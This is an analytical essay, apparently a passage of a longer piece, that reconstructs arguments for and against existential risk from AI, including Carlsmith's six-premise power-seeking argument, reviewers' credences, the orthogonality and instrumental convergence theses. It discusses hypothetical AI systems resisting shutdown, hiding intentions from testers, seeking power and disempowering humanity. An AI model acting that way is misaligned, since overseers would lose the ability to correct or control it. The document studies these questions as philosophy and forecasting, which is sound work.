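# Surfacing unstated premises by reconstructing AI risk arguments

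## What it takes to make an unstated premise explicit

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or some equally permanent loss. Most arguments that this risk is serious depend on misalignment. A system is misaligned when its goals, or the behaviour they lead to, differ from what its developers intended or what people would want. Philosophers also distinguish final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it achieve something else. For a chess program, winning is the final goal and capturing a rook is an instrumental one.

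AI risk arguments appear in books, academic papers and blog posts, rarely with every step written down. Often this is harmless, because everyone would grant the missing step. But sometimes the missing step is the one a sceptic rejects, and the two sides can then argue for years about the steps that were written down. The usual remedy is reconstruction, which means rewriting the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, with the unstated steps added, so that readers can point to the premise they doubt.

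### Why validity is cheap

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. An argument that leaves at least one premise, or its conclusion, unstated is an enthymeme. A logic page from Lander University gives the example "You'll do fine, just follow your heart." The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that everyone who follows their heart does fine, but it is unsound because many people have followed their heart and got into trouble.

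Making an argument valid takes no insight. If a conclusion C does not follow from premises P, adding the bridging conditional "if P, then C" makes it follow. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, pointed out that this move will repair any enthymeme. It makes a hopeless argument valid as easily as a good one, and proof-checking software would accept both.

The bridging conditional is also the weakest premise that makes the argument valid. If some other premise Q, together with P, guarantees C, then Q alone guarantees "if P, then C". So a rule of adding as little as possible would always select the bridging conditional. Nobody would learn anything from it, because anyone who doubted the step from P to C would have the same doubt about the conditional and no new fact to check. For example, someone whose credence (the probability a person gives to a claim)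 is 30% that P is true and C false must give the conditional, as logicians read it, 70%.

Jacquette nevertheless opposes banning all such restatements, because some enthymemes have a legitimate use for them. Generalising the conditional is more informative. According to the chapter *Enthymematic Arguments*, people who argue this way implicitly assume a universal version of the conditional, which generalises over something the argument mentions more than once. In the example about following your heart, that something is "you", and the universal version is the claim about everybody, which one can test on other people.

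Generalising can go too far, however. The open textbook chapter *Implicit premises* starts from the argument that co-sleeping is risky for the baby, so no one should do it. It adds the premise that no one should do anything with a baby that carries a risk to the baby, and calls this the minimum that validity requires. Validity requires a good deal less, and this premise would forbid driving a baby to the doctor. A person who warns against co-sleeping probably thinks that the risk is large, or easy to avoid. A faithful reconstruction keeps what the author meant without adding to it or distorting it, so a reconstruction that attributes the sweeping premise to them is not faithful.

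A useful added premise therefore has to meet four requirements. Together with the stated premises, it must be sufficient for the conclusion. It should claim no more than the argument needs. People should be able to judge it without first deciding whether the conclusion is true, a requirement the bridging conditional fails. And the author, on seeing it, should be willing to accept it as part of the argument. Whether the premise is also necessary is a separate question, which can be tested by supposing it false while holding the rest of the reconstruction fixed. If the conclusion still follows, the argument didn't need the premise.

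Argument theorists disagree about what an analyst does when supplying a missing premise. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a textbook chapter, discusses whether the added material is already implicit in the text or comes from the analyst. It also reports Dan Levi's 1995 view that the problem arises only because analysts insist on laying arguments out as premises and conclusions. *Enthymemes* (2010), a conference paper, builds on earlier work that stressed parsimony and played down charity, the practice of reading an argument as the best one it could be. One practical reason to play down charity is that a very charitable critic can end up defending or refuting an argument that nobody made.

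### A toy example

The argument "being switched off would stop the system reaching its goal, so it will resist being switched off" is a short version of one that has more steps in the serious literature. Its conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premise. Unplugging a chess program would stop it from winning its game, but the program does nothing to prevent this.

The bridging conditional would be "if being switched off would stop the system reaching its goal, it will resist being switched off". Adding it makes the argument valid, but readers learn nothing from it.

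A more substantial repair is to add the premise that the system does whatever raises the chance of achieving its goal. It then follows that the system would resist shutdown, unless resistance wouldn't raise that chance, for example because it was hopeless. This premise can also be judged on its own, but it is very strong. A system that fitted it would lie, steal or bribe an engineer whenever that helped. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a collection of objections to the usual reasoning, gives grounds for doubting that everything with a goal is like this. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in a wide range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity. Someone who rejects the shutdown argument on these grounds may be rejecting a premise that its author never held.

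A weaker repair splits the gap into three claims:

1. The system knows that being switched off would stop it reaching its goal.
2. It is able to resist.
3. No other aim of its outweighs resisting.

Strictly, the argument still needs the premise that a system in this position acts on its strongest aim. This is a much weaker assumption than that the system does whatever raises the chance of achieving one goal. Each of the three claims can be false separately. The first is false of the chess program, which contains no information about a plug. The second may be false of a system with no access to the machines it runs on, and the third is false of a system that gives obeying its operators priority over finishing its task. Researchers would investigate the three claims in different ways, and developers can try to make any one of them false.

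The claim about outweighing is probably the hardest to assess. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work much of this literature builds on, as saying that under fairly wide conditions agents would care "instrumentally to some degree about their own survival". An agent could care about its survival to some degree and still care more about something else. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges the same limit in its own formal result, which gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so is not yet a prediction. A faithful reconstruction of Bostrom might therefore keep the premises and weaken the conclusion to "it will have some reason to resist". That conclusion needs much less support but is also much less alarming.

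### The standard argument and two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed what they took to be the standard argument for existential risk from AI. In slightly different words it runs:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go together with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
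3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The orthogonality thesis comes from Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that "more or less" any degree of intelligence could in principle accompany "more or less" any final goal. His usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The thesis is included in the argument to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to escape our control would also be clever enough to be good.

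Müller and Cannon accept both premises but deny that they can be combined, because each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The singularity claim concerns general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so it would have the abilities of a human mind to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid. Treating instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence does not solve the problem, they say, because orthogonality would then hold only for that part, and the machine in the singularity claim also has the other parts.

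Using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises raises a problem whichever sense is chosen. If it means general intelligence, it includes the human ability to reflect on goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this is a poor way to spend a life, and it would be odd if a mind that surpassed ours in every respect could not do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the superhuman chess and Go programs of 2021 already had it, but they threatened nobody because they had no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account its electricity supply and the people who control it. Müller and Cannon argue that a mind able to widen its view that far could also ask whether its goal is worth having. Believers in the standard argument assume that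 a vastly improved Go player could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go, a limit that looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

They did consider two added premises that might rescue the argument. The first is a form of relativism on which no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to find. This would save the orthogonality thesis, but they complain that people who use the thesis have neither stated nor justified the assumption. The second is that a machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. This premise also needs a defence, and they think it would make the orthogonality thesis superfluous.

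Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied within months that instrumental intelligence suffices for both premises, so the argument is valid after all. His superintelligent paperclip maker can entertain any thought that a human can. But when it asks whether to care about ecosystems instead, its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it does not switch. He allows for exceptions: a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the paperclip maker changes its goal, and then changing would mean more paperclips. Ordinarily, though, an agent judges its final goals by those same goals, and this is the premise that the two-line version of the argument leaves out.

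Häggström also looks for missing premises in the objection. He argues that superior intelligence would keep the paperclip maker harmless only if there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (he calls this moral cognitivism), and any such agent that has learned them will act on them (moral internalism). He calls these premises together the Moral Realism Tall Order, and admits that if they are true, most of his own defence fails. He also admits some circularity, since his account of the paperclip maker assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute.

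Dung's later reply, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, puts the central point more simply. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and not care about their conclusions. Dung also argues that even the Tall Order would not make it safe. He reads internalism as a thesis about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. On this reading, the internalist says that an ethics professor who is unmoved by her own conclusions is not really making moral judgements. A machine that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone would be insincere in the same sense, but still dangerous. This is persuasive against internalism as a claim about concepts. Someone who thinks that grasping a moral truth changes what one wants will not accept Dung's reading, so for them the argument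 is still open.

The two philosophers also posted their paper online for comment, and one reader objected to the phrase about control. Hardly anyone who worries about AI claims that a superintelligence *would* be out of human control, only that it could be. The philosophers agreed that the stronger wording was perhaps not required, and that the argument would then have a different shape. They also offered a more formal version: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk; there is such a prospect; so there is such a risk. This version is valid, but its first premise is a bridging conditional, and the dispute about "intelligence" is now about whether the second premise is true, since one can doubt that a single system could be both out of human control and able to have any goals.

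Another reader found a hidden assumption in the objection, that reflection pushes the goals of all agents in the same direction. The philosophers replied that they perhaps assumed only that the results of reflection are not random. The reader answered that this is not enough, because goals could drift quite systematically towards values hostile to humans. Each side was left with a premise to defend. The standard argument requires that a mind powerful enough to take control could keep a dangerous goal, while the objection requires that such a mind would reason its way to goals that are safe for us.

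The exchange mostly passed over a wider gap between the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, and the conclusion, which is about risk. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom's reasons support a theoretical possibility, but people use the thesis as if it made hostile AI likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis a suitably modest reading, on which training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. To conclude that there is a risk worth worrying about, one has to add the premise that the systems people actually build have a real chance of having goals that conflict with human survival. With that premise, the orthogonality thesis is hardly needed as a premise, because goals that are fairly likely in a superintelligence are obviously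 possible in one. The thesis then serves to rebut one objection to the premise about likelihood. It may be stronger than necessary even for that, since, as Dung notes, the claim that matters is just that a superintelligence could have bad goals.

### Three questions about an added premise

Exposing a gap in an argument does not refute it. AI Impacts lists several gaps in the usual case for AI risk but notes that they may be fillable. To judge how much an added premise matters, one can ask whether the argument needs it, whether the two sides disagree about it, and whether changing someone's mind about it would change their conclusion. A premise that passes the last test is called a crux.

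The argument for AI risk assumes that a superintelligent AI could keep a dangerous goal despite being able to reflect on it, since an AI certain to reason its way out of such a goal before doing any harm would not be a threat. But the goal only has to last until the damage is done. One participant in the online discussion imagined a Go-playing AI that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers, and realises thirty million years later that Go did not matter after all.

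Papers still disagree about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are logically independent. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) treats it as established. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, invoke it against what they see as an unspoken assumption that smarter machines will be more moral. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects it on the ground that evolved intelligence comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. By itself, this argument applies only to organisms. Dung explains that to refute the thesis in general, one would have to show that some problem-solving abilities cannot exist, or cannot be learned, without particular final goals. He cites contrary evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify.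 Such systems become very good at maximising almost any reward, including badly chosen ones. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points. Dung says it is an open question whether almost any reward could also produce the breadth of ability that defines a superintelligence.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, and argues that they are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Moral understanding alone is compatible with orthogonality. The claim about behaviour might seem to challenge orthogonality, but it concerns which goals advanced systems are likely to have, and bad goals could still be possible even if they were unlikely.

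How much it would change the conclusion to settle a premise depends partly on how confident someone already is in that premise. Häggström argues that since we should not be certain of the Tall Order, the risk stays above zero and the conclusion stands. That is correct but very weak, and he is careful to say that by "nonzero" he does not mean "tiny". Let *q* be someone's credence in the Tall Order, *r* the chance of catastrophe if it is false, and *s* the chance if it is true. The overall risk is then *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *r* is 10% and *s* is zero. A person with *q* at 20% puts the risk at 8%, and a person with *q* at 80% puts it at 2%. Proof that the Tall Order is false would raise both to 10%, a small change for the first person and a fivefold one for the second.

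Professional opinion does not support a very high *q*. In the 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% towards internalism, and he thinks realists are less likely than anti-realists to be internalists. It is also not obvious that *s* is zero. Häggström cites a passage where Bostrom supposes that the objectively correct morality is to maximise pleasure. In that case, a superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would have strong moral reasons to rearrange as much matter as it could into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. That would include the matter in human brains, which are far from optimal for producing pleasure.

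## The argument that misaligned AI will seek power, in six premises

The standard argument that Müller and Cannon reconstructed goes straight from two claims about superintelligence to a risk for humanity. It doesn't explain why anyone would build a system with dangerous goals, why people would use it, or why they couldn't stop it afterwards. Carlsmith (2021) supplied those steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

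Carlsmith's argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They plan with a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over humans. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The premises below are slightly shortened and use the names from a questionnaire for his reviewers.

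By 2070:

1. Timelines: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
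5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true, because the probability that all six are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The premises are not independent, so multiplying their unconditional probabilities would be incorrect. For example, trillion-dollar failures are much more likely if unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones and companies have strong reasons to build AI systems.

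Carlsmith's credences in April 2021 were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but left the six figures in the report unchanged. He did not claim much precision. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied from 1% to 10% depending on his mood.

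His doubts are clearest in the two premises at 40%. He expected a fully safe APS system to be very hard to build. But the premise about alignment difficulty compares this with building an unsafe system that still looks attractive, and he was unsure how often an unsafe system would. He thought ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and that a system needs fairly specific incentives to hide its intentions. On disempowerment, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity permanently losing control.

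The argument does not logically need all six premises. Its conclusion follows from the last two alone, that power-seeking AI will permanently disempower humanity and that this will be an existential catastrophe. The first four describe one route to disempowerment and help people estimate how likely it is. Carlsmith acknowledges that there are other routes. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or accidentally deploy one that nobody found attractive. His total probability is therefore a lower bound. Still, he says he would be a lot less worried if any of the premises turned out to be false, so they are cruxes for him even though the conclusion could be true without some of them.

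### What the reviewers doubted

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and give their own credences, and twelve of them allowed it to publish the results. They included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace; the forecaster Eli Lifland; the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel; an anonymous software engineer from an AI research team; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The superforecasters answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their answers. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the medians of their final answers.

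The table shows nine of the twelve reviewers, ordered by their overall estimates. Each estimate is the reviewer's own and may not equal the product of their six credences.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
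| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
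| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Because the credences are multiplied together, the natural measure of disagreement is the ratio between two people's figures. By that measure, the individual reviewers differed most on alignment difficulty (0.1% to 80%) and disempowerment (0.5% to 95%), but Thorstad gave the lowest figure for both. The other eight differed most on timelines, where Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel all gave 30% or less, and on high-impact failures, where the engineer's 10% was far below everyone else's figure. They were much closer on incentives, where none of them gave less than 50%.

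People with very different totals mostly differ by a moderate amount on several premises. Lifland's total is six times Carlsmith's, though he is at most twice as confident in any single premise. The product of Kokotajlo's credences is more than a hundred times that of Garfinkel's. They differ most on alignment difficulty, by a factor of five, followed by disempowerment, by about three, and timelines, by two and a half. If Garfinkel adopted only Kokotajlo's figure for alignment difficulty, he would move from 0.4% to 2%. Thorstad is the exception, because two premises explain nearly all of the gap between him and Carlsmith. Carlsmith's credence is four hundred times Thorstad's on alignment difficulty and eighty times Thorstad's on disempowerment.

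People with similar totals can also disagree sharply about individual premises. Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, while the engineer took this almost for granted and expected people to catch the problems before they became very expensive. If both became certain that APS systems would be built by 2070 and kept their other credences, the engineer's estimate would rise to about 2.5% and Wallace's to about 17% (before any discount for the catastrophe premise, on which he gave no figure). Becoming certain of one premise divides a person's total by their previous credence in it, so it can raise Carlsmith's 5% to at most about 13%.

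The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less confident about the rest. The largest gap was on disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. Carlsmith said he had updated only somewhat towards their estimates, partly because he didn't find the written arguments in their reviews very persuasive. He was least inclined to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting.

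### Premises that the reviews brought out

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel named alignment difficulty as the most important disagreement. He found it hard to see how training a system to be a personal assistant, for example, would accidentally produce one that is competent at conquering the world. The people giving feedback would have to keep rewarding many intermediate kinds of behaviour, such as clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation. Carlsmith had quoted the general rule that it is easier to make a technology that works, such as a plane, than one that works safely. Garfinkel answered that some failures are much less natural than others. Someone could easily make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce them by accident.

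Carlsmith liked the example and, in his reply, identified what the comparison with planes takes for granted. Many people who worry about AI assume that seeking power is a natural failure for any system that plans and understands its situation, because power helps with almost any objective. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and Carlsmith wrote that if it is false, "things are really looking up". He also noticed that how obvious the thesis seems depends on how one describes training. Conquering the world is just one odd behaviour among many if one thinks of training as shaping behaviour, but power-seeking looks more like the default if one thinks of training as giving a system objectives to plan for.

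A different gap came up in the exchange with Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He argued that competition already keeps powerful agents with bad aims, including large states and companies, in check. Misaligned AI systems, he said, would likewise appear in a world full of other capable systems, which people could use to fight back. Carlsmith replied that no single human rules the world and humans constantly compete with each other, but chimpanzees are still powerless. He imagined many AI systems, each maximising clicks on a different website, that held each other in check while humans could no longer compete with any of them. So Aschenbrenner's argument needs the added premise that humans, with the tools they can control, would remain competitive.

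Aschenbrenner pointed out that Carlsmith's argument assumes planning and strategic awareness give a system a competitive advantage in the domains that matter for power. If narrow tools and language models without much planning ability were just as good at defending computer networks or doing research, humans would have plenty of safe help. Carlsmith agreed that this assumption was "a good one to bring out explicitly, and to question". He thought it highly plausible but not guaranteed, and said it would be a big source of comfort if it were false. The assumption supports his premises about both the incentives to build APS systems and the difficulty of stopping them later.

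Carlsmith gave the catastrophe premise 95%, but admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much. Several readers were less sure. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, because he thought systems nobody had managed to correct would probably be only subtly misaligned, and might even have better values than humans. Garfinkel gave it 75%. He imagined a benign dictator who governs well by our standards but will not give up power. He also raised the possibility that humans left in charge would mistreat conscious AI systems, in which case losing power by accident might be the better outcome. He was unsure what counted as disempowerment, and Carlsmith said that humans who could still direct large resources as they wished would not be disempowered in his sense.

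Garfinkel would also have preferred to drop the premise about high-impact failures. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic or a bad economic policy, and these differ greatly in how strongly they suggest that worse is coming. Carlsmith conceded some ambiguity, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for example by running a thriving economy of their own. Humans would then be disempowered even though the premise about failures was false.

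### Whether more stages mean lower estimates

Some readers objected to the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, coined the phrase "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting a claim into many stages, assigning each a moderate probability, and concluding from the small product that the claim is unlikely. Splitting a claim correctly doesn't change its probability, but people are reluctant to assign a stage a probability as high as 98%, and the underestimates compound. Six stages at 95% come to 74%, and six at 80% come to 26%. People also find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities they give later premises stay too low.

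Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this objection in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix that has only three premises: APS systems will be feasible, safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones will cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them about 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and he suspected that even this was too low because he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy.

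The reviewers' numbers show some evidence of the bias. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that he was a little surprised when his credences came to 0.4%, since he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he gave the fallacy as a reason for the difference. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians.

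Carlsmith was sympathetic to the worry but did not think it a reason to stop splitting claims. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he answered that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. The report adds that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He also rewrote the argument twice, once with fewer premises and once in terms of the chance that things go well, and got about the same answer. He acknowledged that this is a weak check, because he had become used to thinking in the six premises and had deliberately made his numbers consistent.

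The fallacy can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, since the two can be compared on the same three premises. Soares is 1.3 times as confident about feasibility, 2.7 times as confident about the difficulty of building safe systems, and almost five times as confident that unsafe ones would lead to catastrophe. Soares himself thought such a large gap had to come from a disagreement about AI. He expects that a system that thinks well enough could defeat everyone else, for instance by designing lethal nanomachines, and that thinking is the only real bottleneck. He also expects this ability to arrive suddenly, because a design that is 90% right doesn't give you 90% of a working nanomachine. Carlsmith pointed out that the first planes flew only hundreds of feet and improved gradually, and that stories about one system taking over are harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology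 or unlimited hacking. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, used all six premises, wrote down his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's, and arrived at 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. So whether people's estimates agree depends mostly on their views about AI, not on dividing the argument into premises.

### A deductive version and a two-premise version

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Dung argues deductively from the following premises. By 2100, it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity. If it is possible, people will build it. Some of this AI will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many actors may try to build it. This misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for many different goals. If AI can disempower humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

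The premises carry no probabilities, so a reader can only accept or reject each one. A reader who is only fairly confident in them learns less from the argument than its form suggests. In a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false can be as high as the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Five premises at 90% each therefore guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely, and five at 80% guarantee no minimum above zero. Using conditional credences, as Carlsmith does, gives an estimate of the conclusion's probability but requires readers to make more judgements.

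Dung's version also has no separate stage at which humans might contain the damage. Whether they could is now part of whether a system counts as "capable" of disempowering humanity. Aschenbrenner, who expects competition to keep misaligned systems in check, could therefore accept Dung's last premise but deny that anyone will build such a system. Garfinkel had suggested to Carlsmith a similar simplification, which defined dangerous systems as those that can correctly predict that certain actions would give them lasting power over their users. Carlsmith preferred to measure capability against today's world, because he wanted the argument to allow for the possibility that defences will improve by the time such systems exist.

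*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) gives an even shorter argument, with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise links the first directly to the conclusion, so the argument is trivially valid. The three philosophers use it to classify the ways a premise could fail, each of which they call a "survival story". Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would lead them to.

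On this picture, humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the estimate is again a product of conditional probabilities. If each story has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%; if that chance is 90%, the risk is about 66%. The multiple-stage worry therefore applies here too, but readers now have to defend each survival story as something that could save us, whereas Carlsmith asks them how likely each step towards disaster is. Lifland had complained in his review that focusing on how catastrophe happens, instead of on what it would take to reach safety, makes people underestimate the risk.

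The product is right only if the four stories cover every case. Suppose that hostile systems exist and nobody can reliably detect them, but they keep each other too weak to destroy us. This is close to what Aschenbrenner expected, and it fits none of the four stories comfortably. It could fall under the first premise if such systems don't count as "extremely powerful", but the list would still need a fifth story, because neither a scientific obstacle nor a ban would have saved us.

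### Reconstructing the sceptics' arguments

Arguments against taking the risk seriously also omit premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) reconstructs three that are common in the press. The distraction argument is that talk about existential risk draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. The argument from human frailty is that the danger lies in what people do with AI, not in AI itself. The checkpoints argument is that people will have many opportunities to intervene before any system can threaten humanity.

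The distraction argument depends on two premises. The first, an empirical one, is that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other. The second is that present harms deserve more attention, which nobody can judge without some view of how likely and how bad an existential catastrophe would be. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only about what people should discuss, and the risk could still be real.

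The argument from human frailty works against Carlsmith only if we assume that a danger comes either from people or from machines. His argument needs both, because incautious or competing actors deploy systems they have reason to distrust, and those systems then seek power. Better human conduct would reduce this risk, but that isn't evidence that the risk is small.

The checkpoints argument is the strongest of the three, and several of the low estimates in the table depend on something like it. It assumes that people will notice the danger, agree to act on it, and act while they still can. Carlsmith especially doubted that they would agree. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. The anonymous engineer thought the comparison with climate change misleading, because far fewer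 actors will be able to build APS systems than can burn fuel. That makes agreement easier. Carlsmith would add, though, that a warning has to come from a system capable enough to frighten governments and still weak enough to stop, and that few such systems may exist.

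## How instrumental convergence gets from useful goals to catastrophe

Carlsmith's premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking both depend on the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's standard statement of the thesis, from 2012, is that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The usual candidates are an agent's survival, keeping its present goals, improving its abilities and acquiring resources.

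The words "implying that" join a claim about what would help an agent to a claim about what agents will do. David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, separates the two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He then adds a third claim, which he thinks the case for existential risk really needs. In slightly different words, the three are:

1. Goal Realization: several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
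2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these values.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Later writers often define instrumental convergence as the first claim alone, and then assume or argue that the second follows.

### From useful to pursued, and from pursued to catastrophic

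Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals. He says he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. So Goal Realization is true of him and money, but it shows only that he has some reason to rob the bank.

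To get from there to a prediction, one has to add roughly what the toy argument about resisting shutdown needed, above all that none of the agent's other aims outweighs this one. Bostrom's own example meets that condition through the choice of agent. He imagines a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, he wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Nothing outweighs the decimals because the machine wants nothing else. An agent with several goals, some of them about people, might behave quite differently. (The step also assumes that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which some philosophers doubt.)

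Goal Pursuit doesn't establish how much power an agent would seek. Most people want their salary, but far fewer pursue money at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. So the third claim needs further support on how much power the agent would want and how little it would mind what happened to us.

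The comparison with people shows that the inference is invalid, but it is much weaker evidence about AI systems. Values that Thorstad shares with most people keep him out of the bank, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems will have similar values.

The case for existential risk also probably doesn't need the third claim in this form. Carlsmith's premises require only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale, which could be true even if most intelligent agents would not. His imagined click-maximising systems could each take a modest share of power and together leave humans with almost none. A person could therefore reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and still be worried. But they would need another reason to expect that some of the systems companies actually build will be dangerous. Instrumental convergence was attractive because it seemed to provide a reason that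 applies to nearly any goal.

### The argument from misalignment

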